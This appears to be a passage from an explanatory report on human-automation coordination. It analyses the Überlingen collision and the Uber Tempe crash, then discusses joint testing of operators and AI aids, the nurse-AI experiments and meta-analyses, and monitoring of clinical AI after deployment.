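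Observability therefore failed between TCAS and the controller, and predictability failed between the two crews. The Boeing pilot followed the TCAS advice within about two seconds, and the system depended on the Tupolev crew following theirs too. But the wording of the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The BFU also found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev crew did not take into account that TCAS had very probably given the other aircraft the opposite advice, which made it especially dangerous to ignore their own.

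The controller had so little time partly because other safeguards had failed in the preceding minutes. Technicians' work on the Zurich radar system had disabled a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nobody had told him the alert was off, and the system did not indicate it. In terms of the Basic Compact, an aid had dropped out without notice. A controller in Karlsruhe received a similar alert 128 seconds before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through. An audible alarm sounded once in the Zurich control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it.

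The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS advice whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. It reasoned that checking with the controller first could use up the time needed to avoid the other aircraft, so crews should act and then report what they are doing.

It also recommended developing a way for TCAS to send its advice to controllers automatically. At Überlingen, this could have given the controller about 7 seconds' notice before he repeated his instruction to descend. That might have been enough to stop him, if he was looking at the screen.

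A rule about whom to obey works only if crews follow it under pressure. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation reposted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), one crew in a near-collision close to Bern in June 2011 followed TCAS at first and then the controller. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### Tempe, 2018

The operators at Überlingen received contradictory instructions, whereas the operator in Tempe, Arizona, received almost no information from the aid until it was too late. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done.

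| Seconds before impact | What the software classified the woman as | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would not enter the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternated between the last two predictions |
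| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second, without an alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

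Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to detect that she was crossing the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict any movement, it predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

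Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over if necessary. But the car did not alert her when the second began. The Basic Compact requires a signal at that point, because the car had reached the limit of what it could handle and depended on her to act.

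An alert at that point would probably have been too late anyway. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 44 miles per hour needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. An operator could brake harder and, on that road, might have stopped from about 1.1 seconds away if the brakes had taken full effect immediately.

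The operator would first have needed time to respond. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had alerted her that the automated driving was disengaging, and she had taken control 3 seconds later. If she had needed 3 seconds again, the car would have had to alert her about 4 seconds before impact, when the software was classifying the woman as a vehicle. This estimate is optimistic, because recognising a person in the dark is harder than taking the wheel when told to.

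The car could have warned the operator earlier only by signalling while its classification was still uncertain. It had detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before impact, and its repeated changes of classification were a sign of trouble. A message such as "unidentified object ahead" would have shown the operator where to look. Warning this early would also have produced more false alarms, and the NTSB's account of this one crash does not show how many.

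The operator's inattention was also a major cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works.

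Observability therefore also failed in the other direction, because the software relied on an operator whose attention it did not check. A camera recorded her, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one.

The car also had Volvo's own warning and emergency braking system, which was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and Volvo had not designed the brakes to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman crossed the road. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at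 less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably show Volvo's system at its best.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. According to Fortune, Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, but this is the company's own estimate for a crash it already knew about.

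### Preparing in quiet periods

Both accidents suggest that much of the coordination has to happen before an emergency. Klein and colleagues describe four ways people coordinate. They can agree explicitly on what to do, follow a convention such as a rule or professional norm, follow a precedent from earlier in the same activity, or rely on the situation to make the next step obvious. Explicit agreement takes the most discussion, so it helps to reach it early. At Überlingen, the crews needed a shared convention, which the manuals and rules did not give them.

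Woods and Patterson describe how on-call space shuttle staff learn the background of the mission before anything goes wrong, so that they can help in an emergency without a long briefing. An aid could support similar preparation by showing the operator, at the start of a shift, which functions are unavailable and when it will hand over control.

Information helps only if people take it in. The two controllers on duty in Zurich had not read the notice about the technical work, and their supervisor had mentioned it only in general terms. A written notice shows at most that people have reached the lowest rung of the joint action ladder. The supervisor could have asked the controllers what they would do differently that night, and their answers would have shown whether they knew that the visual alert was off.

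Operators also need to practise. The Tupolev crew had completed their TCAS training, but could not practise in a simulator because the simulators did not have TCAS. The BFU recommended simulator practice for Russian crews. Such practice might have helped the Tupolev crew follow the TCAS advice without discussing it, although an exercise in which the controller gives the opposite instruction would be a better test than one with TCAS alone.

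### Warning early and handing over gradually

An early warning helps only if the operator can use the extra time. The Tupolev crew had seen the other aircraft on their display and began discussing it about two and a half minutes before the collision. They used the time to work out where it was, but did not settle what they would do if TCAS and the controller disagreed, and had to argue about it in the last 33 seconds.

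An early warning could therefore include what the operator should prepare to do. In the driving example, the service might first announce, "Possible crash ahead, be ready to change lanes." The driver could check her mirrors while the service checked whether there was a crash. If there was none, she would have lost only a few seconds of attention, whereas changing lanes too soon might have taken her onto the wrong road.

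The relay race is a model for handing over control. The waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, so that both runners are near full speed at the exchange. Klein and colleagues add that she should also watch how tired her teammate looks, and start more slowly if he is struggling. An operator who is about to take over from an aid likewise needs to follow the situation before the transfer and have some indication of how well the aid is performing.

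Uber's car gave its operator the most help when the handover was easiest. For expected events, it handed over control gradually. It sounded an alert before leaving the area it had mapped, and if the operator did not take control, it sounded another and began to slow down. For a sudden fault, such as a sensor problem, it gave an alert only as the automated driving disengaged.

A machine can create time for a handover by taking a mild action that the operator can easily reverse. Uber's car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and was travelling at about 20 metres per second. If it had begun to brake gently then, at 2 metres per second squared, it would have taken about 4.9 seconds to cover the distance. That would have given the operator another second and the woman longer to get out of the way. Gentle braking for a false alarm would have been a nuisance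 to passengers and the driver behind, but less dangerous than an emergency stop.

### When the aid should act alone

Sometimes no earlier warning is possible, and the designer has to decide whether the aid should wait for the operator at all. Suppose that some action is necessary, and that doing nothing is as harmful as doing the wrong thing. Let *a* be the probability that the aid chooses correctly, *q* the probability that the operator responds in time, and *r* the probability that a timely response is correct. The aid should act alone if

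*a* > *q* × *r*

Suppose the aid is right 80 per cent of the time and the operator 95 per cent. If the operator responds in time in 90 per cent of cases, waiting for her succeeds about 86 per cent of the time, so the aid should wait. If she responds in time in only half the cases, waiting succeeds about 48 per cent of the time, so the aid should act. In this example, the aid should act if she responds in time in fewer than about 84 per cent of cases, even though she is more accurate.

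The formula leaves out false alarms, which were Uber's reason for keeping the system from braking. If the aid often detects hazards that do not exist, it will cause harm by acting alone that waiting would have avoided. The designer then has to compare that harm with the harm of waiting when a hazard is real, as with approval and veto. The designer may also be able to divide the action, so that the aid brakes by itself but the operator decides whether to steer.

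Even when the aid acts alone, the operator has to deal with the result. A driver whose car brakes suddenly needs to know why, and whether it is about to release the brakes. The aid should say what it is doing in a few words and leave the explanation until later. The Boeing crew likewise had to report their descent when they followed TCAS, because the controller still needed to know about it.

### Windows too short for a joint decision

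One could object that joint activity theory has nothing to offer when an aid has to act within a second. The operator has no time to observe its reasoning, predict its choice and redirect it, so on this view the designer only needs an accurate machine.

When there are only seconds to act, coordination moves to an earlier stage, when people decide what the aid may do and who should yield to whom. For example, the rule that pilots follow TCAS removes the decision from the cockpit, but only because regulators, airlines and controllers have already settled it. The three requirements still apply at that earlier stage. Operators should be able to see the limits the aid will use, predict what it will do when it reaches them, and get them changed.

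Uber's engineers had also set limits in advance: a maximum braking force, a one-second delay, and a rule against braking hard merely to soften a collision. These choices largely determined what the car would do in the last 1.2 seconds, and they left the emergency to an operator who would get no alert until it was almost over. If the engineers had worked through those 1.2 seconds from the operator's side, they would have found that she had no time to do her part.

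This reply does not fully answer the objection. People who set limits in advance have time to think, but they can plan only for situations they foresee. Uber's designers had not allowed for a pedestrian crossing in the middle of the block. Experience on the road does not necessarily expose such a gap. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

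## Testing the operator and the aid together

Ordinary use may not expose a rare failure, so testers have to stage one to see how well an operator and an aid handle it together. Developers more often test the aid alone. According to *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024), the designers of many military systems assume that a person will correct the machine's errors, but generally do not test this assumption effectively. They also tend to overlook that a person may overrule a machine that was right.

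### Why separate scores do not predict joint performance

In a hypothetical test, an aid gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases. Operators working alone get 72 of those 90 cases right and 7 of the other 10, for a total of 79. These figures don't determine how well the operators will do with the aid, because that depends on when they follow it.

| How the operators use the aid | Correct when the aid is right (of 90) | Correct when the aid is wrong (of 10) | Total |
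|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 72 | 7 | 79 |
| They accept every answer | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| They follow it about half the time | 81 | 3 | 84 |
| They follow it only when it is right | 90 | 7 | 97 |

The aid and the operators' own abilities are the same in every row. Suppose a trial produces the third row. The operators' average accuracy has risen from 79 to 84 per cent, but in the 10 cases where the aid is wrong, it has fallen from 70 to 30 per cent. Someone who saw only the average would probably call the trial a success and miss this drop.

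A little algebra shows what went wrong. Let *R* be the probability that an operator follows the aid, and *p* her accuracy when she works alone. Both can differ between the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong. If an operator who does not follow the aid does as well as she would have done alone, then

accuracy when the aid is right = *R*<sub>right</sub> + (1 − *R*<sub>right</sub>) × *p*<sub>right</sub>

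accuracy when the aid is wrong = (1 − *R*<sub>wrong</sub>) × *p*<sub>wrong</sub>

Substituting 90 and 80 per cent into the first line gives an *R*<sub>right</sub> of 50 per cent, and substituting 30 and 70 per cent into the second gives an *R*<sub>wrong</sub> of 57 per cent. The operators are therefore slightly more likely to follow the aid when it is wrong than when it is right. We could not have calculated this from the separate accuracies of the aid and the operators, because *R* can be measured only when the two work together.

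Tajima, in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models the same problem with one value of *R* for all cases. If *A* is the aid's accuracy,

joint error = *R* × (1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*) × (1 − *p*)

With a single *R*, the joint error always lies between the aid's error and the operator's, so the pair can never do better than both in this model. A pair can do so only if the operator follows the aid more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

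Tajima uses a version of the model to estimate how accurate an aid must be. For a novice nurse with a complex task, predicted error stays below 10 per cent only if the aid is right at least 89 per cent of the time. A hospital should not adopt that figure as a standard. This version assumes that a nurse who acts on her own judgement is always right, and Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative. He estimated reliance from experiments in which members of the public predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again.

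In one of those experiments, participants' final answers agreed with a model's predictions 64 per cent of the time when the model was right in half of the cases, and 66 per cent of the time when it was right in 80 per cent. Some of this agreement would have occurred without any advice, but the much more accurate model had almost no extra influence. People may therefore give a poor aid nearly as much weight as a good one.

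### What an average leaves out

The improvement from 79 to 84 per cent also depends on the mix of cases. In the invented trial, the aid adds 10 points where it is right and costs 40 where it is wrong. The gains and losses cancel out when

10 × *A* = 40 × (1 − *A*)

which gives an *A* of 80 per cent. If a hospital began to admit more of the patients whom the aid handles badly, and the aid's accuracy fell below 80 per cent, nurses would do worse with the aid than without it. Nothing about the nurses or the software would have changed.

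Errors also differ in how much harm they do. With the aid, the operators make 9 fewer errors in the 90 cases and 4 more in the 10. If each added error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as each prevented error, the aid does more harm than good. This could easily happen on a ward, where a needless visit to a stable patient takes a few minutes and a missed emergency may be fatal.

Tests need to measure whether the aid helps operators, because operators' own impressions can be wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so they may no longer slow developers down. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which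 is a reason to distrust favourable reports from users of any aid.

### Joint Activity Testing

Joint Activity Testing measures how well people and a machine do together as their situation gets harder. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and others at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab have developed it since 2020. The difficulty can come from the work itself, such as the number of patients who need attention at once. For an aid that gives recommendations, it can also come from the aid, whose advice may be good, middling or misleading. A test of the second kind runs as follows:

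1. Decide what counts as good joint performance, and how to score the aid's performance on each case.
2. Choose cases in which the aid does well, cases in which it does moderately well, and cases in which it is badly wrong.
3. Have operators work on the cases without the aid.
4. Have operators work on the same cases with each version of the aid under consideration.
5. Plot joint performance against the aid's performance, with a separate line for each version and one for work without the aid.
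6. Find where the aid starts to do more harm than good, and how steeply performance falls beyond that point.

The cases need known outcomes, so historical records are convenient. An operator who has already judged a case may remember it, so the tester should give half of the operators a case with the aid and the other half the same case without it, then swap the groups for the next case. The order of the cases should vary too, because an operator who has just caught one error may be more suspicious of the next recommendation.

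Suppose the ward aid from the earlier examples displays the probability that a patient will soon need emergency care. Nurses rate their concern from 0 to 10, and all the patients in this part of the test did need emergency care, so a higher rating is better. The hospital is comparing display A, which shows the probability in large type, with display B, which shows it in small type beside a chart of the patient's readings. All the figures are invented.

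| Probability shown for an emergency patient | Average concern without the aid | With display A | With display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (good) | 7.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 50% (middling) | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 10% (misleading) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

If 80 per cent of emergency patients get a good prediction, 10 per cent a middling one and 10 per cent a misleading one, the average is 7.8 with display A and 7.7 with display B, so a hospital that looked only at averages would choose A. On the graph, A's line falls below the nurses' unaided rating when the displayed probability is below about 60 per cent, and ends 3.5 points below it. Most hospitals would surely prefer B, whose line crosses at about 43 per cent and ends only 1 point below the unaided rating.

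The hospital would also have to test the nurses and the display together on cases where the patient did not need emergency care, because a display that made nurses worry about every patient would do very well in a test that included only emergencies.

Ohio State University's licensing page for the method, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, calls such plots Joint Performance Graphs and uses "brittleness" to mean a collapse in performance under difficult conditions. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, say they designed the method to help testers anticipate situations outside the test. The shape of a line gives some basis for this, since a steady decline suggests that slightly worse advice will do slightly more damage. But an operator and aid could also cope well up to some point and then fail abruptly, and a test with only three levels of difficulty might miss that point.

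Morey, Rayo and David Woods acknowledge in AI Frontiers that the method takes planning and expertise, and that it costs more and takes longer than running an algorithm on stored data. They are working on software and a simplified guide so that developers can test earlier, before a redesign becomes too expensive. They also report that every test so far has revealed significant vulnerabilities, although each aid had performed impressively alone. These results support testing people and machines together, but a method that deliberately includes an aid's worst cases is likely to find some weakness in almost any aid.

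Other researchers vary when the trouble occurs instead of how severe it is. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method that tracks the people and the machine before, during and after a disturbance in a simulator. This could show how long they take to recover, which a single rating per case cannot. The report calls such methods promising but recommends more research to validate them.

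### A cheaper check beforehand

A designer can remove some faults before recruiting any operators. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen rules of thumb for inspecting a design, drawn from a review of 120 articles. A reviewer rates how well the design follows each rule, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied), and briefly explains the rating.

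One rule is to show data in context, as the ward monitor described earlier does by plotting each reading against the patient's usual range. A nurse can then see that a low heart rate alarm means little for a marathon runner. Another rule is "minimum viable technology assertiveness": a machine should present its conclusions no more forcefully than the work requires. Display A in the invented test would probably score badly on this rule.

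Jalaeian and colleagues revised the rules after eight practitioners had tried them on five designs, and again after 13 others had each used them to assess two technologies. These trials improved the wording and the process but did not test whether highly rated designs lead to better joint performance. Rayo himself says that a technology that does well on the rules "probably still isn't quite ready", and recommends testing it with people.

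### An experiment with student nurses

Morey, Rayo and Woods published their largest experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the task, in which they monitored patients remotely and judged who was likely to need urgent care. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. The screen always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the support from the AI took one of four forms:

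- no support;
- a prediction, given as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who later had an emergency and low concern for the others.

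Morey, Rayo and Woods report in AI Frontiers that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with support than without it when the predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

These percentages measure the change in concern against the gap between participants' ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without support, so a loss can exceed 100 per cent. Suppose they had rated emergency patients 7 and the others 4 on average, a gap of 3 points. A gain of 60 per cent would be a shift of 1.8 points in the right direction. A loss of 100 per cent would be a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction, enough to make an emergency patient seem no more worrying than a stable one. Participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, when a misleading prediction accompanied a case.

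The algorithm struggled with some patients whom the nurses judged easily without it. When the nurses saw its misleading predictions for these patients, they lost that advantage instead of correcting the algorithm. Separate tests of the algorithm and the nurses would have suggested a good match, because neither was better in every case.

The annotations did little to prevent this. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, even where the data they pointed to did not support the prediction. On their own, they had the same kind of effect as the prediction, but weaker. Rayo thinks the prediction, which appeared in a solid red bar, overrode whatever effect the annotations had. The experiment tested only this form of explanation, so another might do better, especially beside a less prominent prediction. But like the experiments on explanations described earlier, this one gives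 designers no reason to assume that showing the aid's reasons will protect operators from its mistakes.

Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that the participants were neither lazy nor deliberately leaving the decision to the algorithm. Their further analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was right, and they conclude that the aid changed how people thought about the patients. The ratings are also consistent with a simpler explanation, which is that someone who believes an algorithm is usually right has good reason to move her rating towards its prediction, and will sometimes move it the wrong way, as she would with any evidence that is occasionally wrong. In the invented example of 100 decisions, operators who accepted every answer made all 10 of the aid's mistakes but still did better overall than those who followed it half the time. Evaluators therefore have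 to weigh losses in the misleading cases against gains elsewhere, and against what a better display could achieve.

### How far the result extends

The experiment is large for this kind of research, since most of the lab's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants. But nearly all the participants were students, and although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced nurses would respond. The students took part as part of a course, and some may have been less careful than they would be with a patient.

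The small number of cases is a more serious limit. With 462 participants, the researchers could estimate quite precisely how people respond to these ten patients, but much less precisely how they would respond to others, because each case has its own pattern of readings and its own kind of error. If three of the ten predictions were badly wrong, the estimate of harm would be based on only three patients, however many students took part.

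The researchers also chose the cases to include strong and weak predictions. This is right for such a test, but the results do not show how often an aid would mislead nurses on a ward. To estimate the overall effect, a hospital would have to weight the results for each level of performance by how often that level occurs among its own patients.

The experiment also differed from work on a ward because no patient depended on the answers. A nurse who is unsure about a real patient can visit the bedside, ask a colleague or look again in ten minutes, and so might catch some errors that she would miss when rating from a screen. She may also have less time and several patients to look after, and people under time pressure tend to do less of the checking that protects them from bad advice. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

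According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers propose two minimum requirements for safety-critical work: evaluating people and AI together, and covering the full range of the AI's performance, from strong to weak. This experiment provides only part of the support for both requirements. The second also follows from the arithmetic of averages, which would apply even if experienced nurses were much harder to mislead.

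### Correct and incorrect advice in other experiments

Bad advice can mislead experienced clinicians too. Tajima cites an experiment by Kücking and others in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether the skin around wounds was macerated (softened by moisture). Correct advice from an AI system multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 10. For someone who would otherwise have been right half the time, that would raise accuracy to about 91 per cent. Incorrect advice made the participants significantly less accurate.

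In that experiment, clinicians with more work experience were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But Morey, Rayo and Woods write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. Both claims could be true, because experience may help more with a judgement that clinicians make often and can check by looking at the wound than with forecasting an emergency from a screen. A hospital can't tell from either source whether experience will protect against its own aid's mistakes, so it should include experienced staff in its tests.

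### What the meta-analyses add

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It examined human augmentation, in which people do better with AI than without it, and human-AI synergy, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

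To combine measures as different as accuracy and quality, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The average *g* for augmentation was 0.64, so if scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. The average for synergy was −0.23, so the pairs did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

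The invented trial has the same pattern. The operators scored 79 alone, the aid scored 90 alone and the pair scored 84, so the aid helped the operators but the operators made the aid's answers worse. Someone who compared the pair only with the operators would have missed the second effect.

The results depended strongly on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI on two different tasks:

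| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One hypothesis is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust their own judgement. This ability would matter a great deal, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In the nurse experiment, however, participants followed misleading predictions even for patients they could easily judge without help. Someone who is good at a task may therefore still fail to recognise when to trust herself in a particular case, and the hypothesis could hold on average over whole tasks but not in the cases that worry a hospital most.

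Synergy also depended on the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose among fixed options, as they do with most decision aids, and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the second figure could be due to chance. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read studies and extract the results, and plan to keep the analysis up to date the same way. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The average was 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. Even with more capable AI, then, people working with AI still did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

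The synergy figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether the person improved the AI's answers or made them worse. The automated method is another reason for caution, because the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, in what they describe as a sanity check. A second AI agent largely agreed with the first, but both could have made the same mistakes.

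The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2026 version, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The two analyses covered different experiments and different kinds of AI, and the researchers warn that such associations do not establish causes. Even if explanations did produce the larger gains, they may only have made the AI's advice more persuasive, which would fit with the analysis finding the link only for augmentation.

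The 2026 analysis also found higher augmentation and synergy when people and AI handled different parts of the task. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer result is encouraging for designers who use interdependence analysis to divide tasks between people and AI, but evidence for the method would have to come from experiments that compare different divisions of the same task.

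| Evidence | Participants | Main comparison | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse experiment | 450 students, 12 nurses | With and without AI, at different levels of AI performance | How often nurses would be misled in practice |
| Wound experiment, cited by Tajima | 223 physicians and nurses | Correct and incorrect advice | Whether the result applies to forecasts or continuous monitoring |
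| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People in 106 experiments | Pair with person alone, and with the better of person and AI | What happens in the cases the AI gets wrong |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People in 420 papers, generative AI only | The same, but few experiments measured AI alone | The same, and whether the automated extraction is accurate |

In all four studies, AI support helped people on average or when it was right. The two clinical experiments also show that wrong advice can make people perform worse than they would have alone. The meta-analyses cannot confirm this because they pool each experiment's good and bad cases, and an average augmentation of 0.64 could include large losses in a minority of cases. A good test would therefore combine the designs by measuring the operator alone, the aid alone and the two together, and reporting all three separately for the aid's good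 and bad cases.

### What to record after release

A test before release covers a limited number of cases, so finding no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If an aid will cause nurses to miss 3 per cent of emergencies, a test with 100 emergencies still has about a 5 per cent chance of including no such failure (0.97<sup>100</sup>). The patients, staff and software will also change. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring joint performance on the wards, and repeat the earlier test when an update may have changed which cases the aid gets wrong.

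There is still little evidence from testing the operator and the aid together. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out parts of nursing work, found 13 reports that met its criteria, but only two of these evaluated nurses and AI working together in live practice.

Routine records from infusion pumps can help measure how well an operator and a device work together. A pump delivers a drug or fluid into a vein and sounds an alarm when, for example, air enters the line or something blocks it. It makes few decisions, but its log can show when the alarm sounded and when someone restored the flow. Waterson and Bedner (2019), in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, used such logs to study critical drugs that the body clears quickly, for which even a short interruption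 can be dangerous. Both worked for a company that makes pumps. The time from interruption to recovery measures joint performance because it depends on the alarm, the nurse and how easily the nurse can fix the problem.

Alarms are frequent enough to make average response times misleading. *The effect of an IoT-based intelligent infusion monitoring system* covers a year in which 99 monitoring devices produced 114,793 alarms, or about two per infusion. Nurses responded to alarms for air in the line after 1.8 minutes on average, and to those for a completed infusion after 2.5 minutes, which suggests that they gave priority to the more dangerous problem. But IVTeam's *Infusion pump alerts and alarms impact clinical care* describes a much larger set of 745,641 infusions, in which 8 per cent of alarms took more than 4 minutes to resolve. At that rate, a ward with 200 alarms a day would have 16 that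 took this long. The hospital needs to know whether those alarms involved urgent drugs or fluids that could wait.

For the ward aid, a useful record would connect each signal with what the nurse did and what happened to the patient.

| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The aid's output, the readings behind it, the time and the software version | Whether an error came from the sensors, the model or an update |
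| The nurse's next action and its time, including no action | Whether nurses are responding more slowly, or to the wrong warnings |
| Corrections, overrides and periods when someone switched the aid off | Where nurses disagree with the aid or work around it |
| For a random sample of patients, the nurse's judgement before she sees the aid's output | Whether the aid changes judgements for better or worse |
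| Emergencies that followed no warning | What the aid misses, and whether the nurses still catch it |

The last row needs a separate search of patient records, because a log of warnings does not show when the aid should have given one and did not. False alarms are also hard to count. If a nurse responds to a warning and treats the patient in time, no emergency follows, and a careless analyst would record the warning as false. Someone with clinical knowledge has to review at least a sample of the warnings.

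*NAIL-G*, a framework for the use of AI in nursing, suggests simpler indicators, such as the share of AI recommendations that staff check independently, the number of incidents each quarter and how long they take to resolve. These are easy to track but can be ambiguous. Fewer incident reports could mean that the aid has improved, or that nurses have stopped noticing its errors. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether operators' behaviour, including how many displays they open, can predict correct responses to alarms. If a ward found that such a measure predicted correct responses among its own staff, a change in it might give warning before anyone was harmed.

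### Signs that coordination is failing

The clearest sign is that operators no longer treat good and bad advice differently. In the earlier example, the ward aid gave 59 warnings in 1,000 hours of patient data, of which 9 were genuine. Suppose that a hospital compares two such periods:

| Prompt responses | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| To genuine warnings | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| To false warnings | 25 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
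| To all warnings | 33 of 59 | 33 of 59 |

Nurses responded promptly to 56 per cent of warnings in each period. In the first period, they were much more likely to respond promptly to a genuine warning than to a false one, perhaps because they checked the patient's readings. By the second, that difference had disappeared. Each period had only nine genuine warnings, so the change could easily be chance, and the hospital should collect more data before it concludes that nurses have changed their habits. It should investigate now why nurses were slow to respond to four patients who needed them.

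Other signs appear in how people work. Nurses may enter the same correction every day because the aid does not retain it, or accept warnings so quickly that they cannot have read them. They may stop visiting patients the aid rates as low risk, which removes the second source of evidence that the original design relied on. A fall in overrides is harder to interpret because either better advice or less scrutiny could cause it.

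*From model failure to system harm*, which proposes a way to monitor healthcare AI, recommends that each organisation decide in advance how bad these figures can get before it acts, and test those limits. It gives no universal limits because an acceptable rate of errors or delays depends on the patients, the staffing and the alternatives. For example, a ward might decide that if nurses miss two emergencies in a month after the aid showed a low risk, it will switch off the displayed probability but keep the chart of readings. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for the ward to explain away the second missed emergency.

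Morey, Rayo and Woods caution in AI Frontiers that patching each failure can introduce new faults and that no series of patches will cover everything, so they want evaluations to help people recognise and recover from unexpected errors. Nurses can practise this in a simulator, but not with false predictions planted among real patients. The hospital can use records of past patients whom the aid misjudged and see whether the nurses notice in time to help.
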